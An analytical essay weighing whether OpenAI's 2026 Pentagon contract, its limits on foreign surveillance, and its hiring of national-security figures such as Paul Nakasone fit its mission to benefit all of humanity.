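OpenAI's argument about access is weaker than it looks, because nobody was about to deny the Pentagon advanced AI. Anthropic was refusing only two kinds of use, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Altman told staff that a less careful company would do the work if OpenAI didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that democracies would otherwise lack advanced AI.

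His point about less careful companies does support a different argument, that OpenAI can do some good by being the supplier with better safeguards. It requires no claims about the balance of power and may be OpenAI's best argument. But it depends on those safeguards working, and it would also justify supplying almost any customer who could otherwise buy from a less careful company.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Humanity could benefit from democracies having powerful AI and still be harmed when one of them uses it in a particular war. A lawful use can harm even Americans, as in Amodei's example of the government assembling purchased data into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and, apart from its red lines, mostly leaves the judgement to the customer. In July it wrote that hard choices about force and privacy belong to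 governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law.

Altman defended this on principle, saying people should be "terrified" of a private company that settles the most important ethical questions for everyone else. He has a point, since few people would want OpenAI to run American foreign policy. But a company can decline to help with a war without deciding whether the country fights it. If OpenAI owes a duty to humanity, it has to form some view of whether its work helps humanity, and it can't leave that question entirely to a government whose duty is only to Americans.

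### The argument that OpenAI has taken sides

The case against military work is that humanity includes the people whom the Pentagon watches or bombs, while the Pentagon exists to serve the United States. A company that helps it therefore favours some people over others, so its duty to humanity is no longer impartial. Biddle argues along these lines, contrasting OpenAI's "nationalist pivot" with a founding vision of technology for "all people as people, not citizens".

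OpenAI's defenders can agree that the Pentagon's targets are part of humanity and still argue that benefiting humanity can't mean benefiting every person with every product. A tool that finds security flaws is bad for criminal hackers, and nobody thinks OpenAI should withhold it for their sake. The founders' phrase "humanity as a whole" fits this reading. The argument is fair, but people on the losing side of a military operation may be killed, and many of them will have done nothing wrong. The benefit to everyone else would have to be large and fairly certain to outweigh that harm.

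The American military serves America, but other people often benefit too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that OpenAI has opened Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, to Ukraine. When Biddle asked about the company's change of tone, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois declined to explain it but said the United States was "uniquely positioned to help shape global norms" for safe and beneficial AI. But when American interests and everyone else's diverge, the Pentagon will follow American interests, and Altman has told his staff that they don't get to weigh in on particular wars.

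The weakest step is the last one, because impartiality doesn't require neutrality. Someone who cares equally about Russians and Ukrainians can still want Ukraine to shoot down the missiles aimed at its cities. Similarly, trust law requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to give due regard to each of them, but not to treat them all the same. OpenAI can therefore help one army without breaching an impartial duty, provided that it would choose the same side if it counted everyone's interests equally.

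The July principles contain some evidence that military work wouldn't always fit a mission to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI says its location is "both a practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions. A French company could say the same about France, and a Chinese company about China, so this reason can't come from a duty to humanity. OpenAI also admits that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that in those cases "strategic alignment may matter". OpenAI could therefore view a government more favorably because it is useful to Washington, though OpenAI adds that alignment shouldn't settle the question by itself.

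So Biddle has good grounds for saying that OpenAI now favours the United States, but the military work alone doesn't prove it. His complaint that OpenAI "never attempts to reconcile" its support for American security with its duty to the whole planet is out of date. The July principles attempt to do this, and their balance-of-power argument is at least addressed to everyone.

### Surveillance of people abroad

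Foreign surveillance is the hardest case for both sides. During the weekend of the deal, Altman wrote on X that he had accepted the military would do "some amount of surveillance on foreigners". He noted that foreign governments try to do it to Americans, but wrote, "I still don't like it." He also said he respected the democratic process and added, "I don't think this is up to me to decide."

OpenAI's limits on mass surveillance protect people differently depending on their nationality and where they are:

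| Person | Published contract | July 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| An American in Ohio | Protected | Protected |
| An American in Nairobi | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A French student in Ohio | Probably not protected | Protected |
| A Kenyan in Nairobi | Not protected | Not protected |

Suppose the Pentagon buys location data from every phone in Nairobi, a city of more than four million people, and an analyst asks an OpenAI model to work out who has been meeting whom in order to find one arms smuggler. If the phones were in Ohio, this would be mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI would say it was forbidden. Because they are in Nairobi, the published contract seems to require only that the Pentagon obey the applicable law and have a defined foreign-intelligence purpose, such as, presumably, looking for a smuggler.

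The Kenyans would have some protection. OpenAI bans software from making high-stakes decisions about identifiable people on its own, with no exception for foreigners, so the model couldn't put someone on an arrest list without a person's judgement. The principles also rule out helping with war crimes and other gross violations of human rights, wherever the victims live. But neither rule would stop the model from mapping the private lives of four million people.

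OpenAI explains the difference by saying that mass domestic surveillance can undermine democratic institutions and the relationship between a government and the people under its jurisdiction. This fits its larger argument. If humanity needs American power to stay democratic, spying on the Americans who are supposed to keep that power in check is especially dangerous. But this is a reason to protect Americans for the sake of their democracy. It largely leaves out the harm to the person being watched, which is much the same wherever that person lives.

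Altman's appeal to the democratic process has the same gap. It is a good answer to an American who dislikes the surveillance and can vote, sue or write to a senator, but the people of Nairobi had no part in that process. His remark that foreign governments do the same to Americans doesn't help them much either, since most Kenyans take no part in such spying.

A stronger defense is that foreign intelligence often benefits people outside the country that collects it. American agencies warned publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine in 2022, and governments need intelligence to check whether others are keeping to arms treaties. If all foreign surveillance were wrong, collecting this intelligence would be wrong too. Someone who cared about everyone equally would probably want democracies to do some foreign surveillance.

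That argument supports some foreign surveillance, but OpenAI has published no limit on how much. Its leaders told staff that national-security officers need foreign surveillance, which doesn't show that they need to watch everyone. For Americans, OpenAI distinguishes between watching suspects under legal limits and watching the population. It could draw the same line abroad, so that an analyst could use a model to track a suspected smuggler but not all of a city's residents. The Pentagon might have refused such a term, given how hard it fought over domestic surveillance.

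OpenAI acknowledges in the principles that foreign intelligence should have "appropriate limits" but doesn't specify any. Foreign intelligence is the part of its military work that fits the mission worst. Altman's dislike of the practice suggests he thinks foreigners' privacy matters, but both the published contract and the principles give it far less weight than Americans' privacy.

### A general on the board

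People who think OpenAI has changed more than its wording often point to the people it recruits. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board. Until that February he had run both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, counted more than a dozen former national-security officials OpenAI had recruited. The magazine argued that the company, which spends far more than it earns, was trying to cover the gap with military money.

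Jacobin's explanation doesn't fit the known figures very well. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract was capped at $200 million, which is little help to a company with costs in the billions. OpenAI may expect much larger contracts later, and goodwill in Washington could be worth more to it than the contracts.

Nakasone's appointment also has an innocent explanation. Foreign spies would want to steal OpenAI's models, and few people know more about stopping them. Anyone who worries about dangerous AI spreading should want the models well guarded. Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose sole duty is to the mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition adds that directors of the new corporation may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security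 decisions.

This rule keeps profit out of those decisions, but it doesn't define what benefits humanity. A director who spent decades defending the United States might believe that a stronger America is good for everyone, and could vote accordingly without breaking any rule. No vote by Nakasone on military work is public, so outsiders can't tell whether he has influenced it. It is also unclear whether directors would treat a Pentagon contract as a safety decision or as ordinary business.

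OpenAI has also shown interest in selling to NATO, the Western military alliance. This fits better than a Pentagon contract alone with its claim to be helping democracies in general. NATO's 32 members have close to a billion people, so the work would serve about one person in eight, compared with one in 25 for the United States alone. It would still be work for one side, and NATO membership is based on a treaty rather than on how democratic each government is.

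OpenAI hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll in November 2026 for a newly created role, according to *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026). As senior counselor for national security modernization, he will mainly help American allies use AI responsibly, Constantin reported. Altman welcomed him, saying the United States had an "extraordinary opportunity" to join other countries in spreading "democratic AI". This statement focused on what the United States could do, with OpenAI as one of its suppliers, whereas in 2015 Altman had talked about what OpenAI could do for the world.

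These appointments are good evidence that OpenAI wants to be useful to Western governments and knows whom to hire. They are weaker evidence about the mission, because a company could hire the same people to limit its military work. OpenAI also hired Sarah Yager from Human Rights Watch. Nakasone's appointment probably matters most because a director, unlike an adviser, has a vote.

### Had OpenAI always expected to work with governments?

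OpenAI's mission may have survived intact because OpenAI never meant to avoid the military. In 2016 The New Yorker asked Altman about supplying the Pentagon. He said he loved his country, "But some things we will never do with the Department of Defense." This implies that OpenAI might do other things. He had worked on a DARPA project involving drone helicopters at Stanford, and said he felt conflicted because the Pentagon had "the world's best cyber command". A former head of Cyber Command was on OpenAI's board less than eight years later. LittleSis' *Chris Lynch and Sam Altman have/had a professional relationship* reproduces the 2016 passage.

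OpenAI also considered raising money from governments in its early years, though it disputes how seriously. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises New Yorker reporting on a "countries plan", in which OpenAI would have enriched itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma that "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI says people only informally discussed ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations.

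If Clark's account is right, OpenAI was thinking about selling to governments long before it dropped the military ban. The account would also make it harder to argue that OpenAI's present policy is an old one, because a company that would consider taking money from both the American and Russian governments wasn't yet committed to the idea that democracies should hold the power.

OpenAI's former written ban on "military and warfare" use also suggests that the company had not always expected to work with armed forces. By Makanju's account, many people thought the ban excluded even worthwhile projects, and a company that expected to do military work could have written a narrower one.

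Latsonas (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, an essay about whether OpenAI can serve both humanity and its shareholders, imagines a friend called Ben who lectures everyone about the wrongs of eating meat, then orders a steak and explains that he has reconsidered. The comparison also applies to OpenAI's decision to drop its ban on military use. Changing a position isn't hypocrisy, and the new position may be right, but others are entitled to ask what persuaded the company.

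OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024 without announcing it, and gave few of its reasons at the time. It has since given decent ones, such as better safeguards and growing threats. In April 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he keeps that promise, the next such change should be easier to judge.

The biggest change was in OpenAI's idea of how AI would benefit humanity. In 2015 the founders wanted to prevent dangerous concentrations of power by spreading the technology so widely that nobody would have to choose between governments. By 2026 OpenAI had chosen which governments to work with, and was relying on elections, courts and inspectors to hold them accountable. Altman still wants to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but very few people can use a model on a classified network.

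The newer idea may be more realistic, since a world in which everyone, including ISIS, has equally powerful AI seems unsafe. But it depends heavily on oversight, and OpenAI wrote in August that traditional oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams have to review systems that work at machine speed. The New Yorker wrote in 2016 that Altman wanted to help strengthen the military "and then to defend the world from its newfound strength". Ten years later, OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon with its models and offering to help the officials responsible for overseeing how governments use them.
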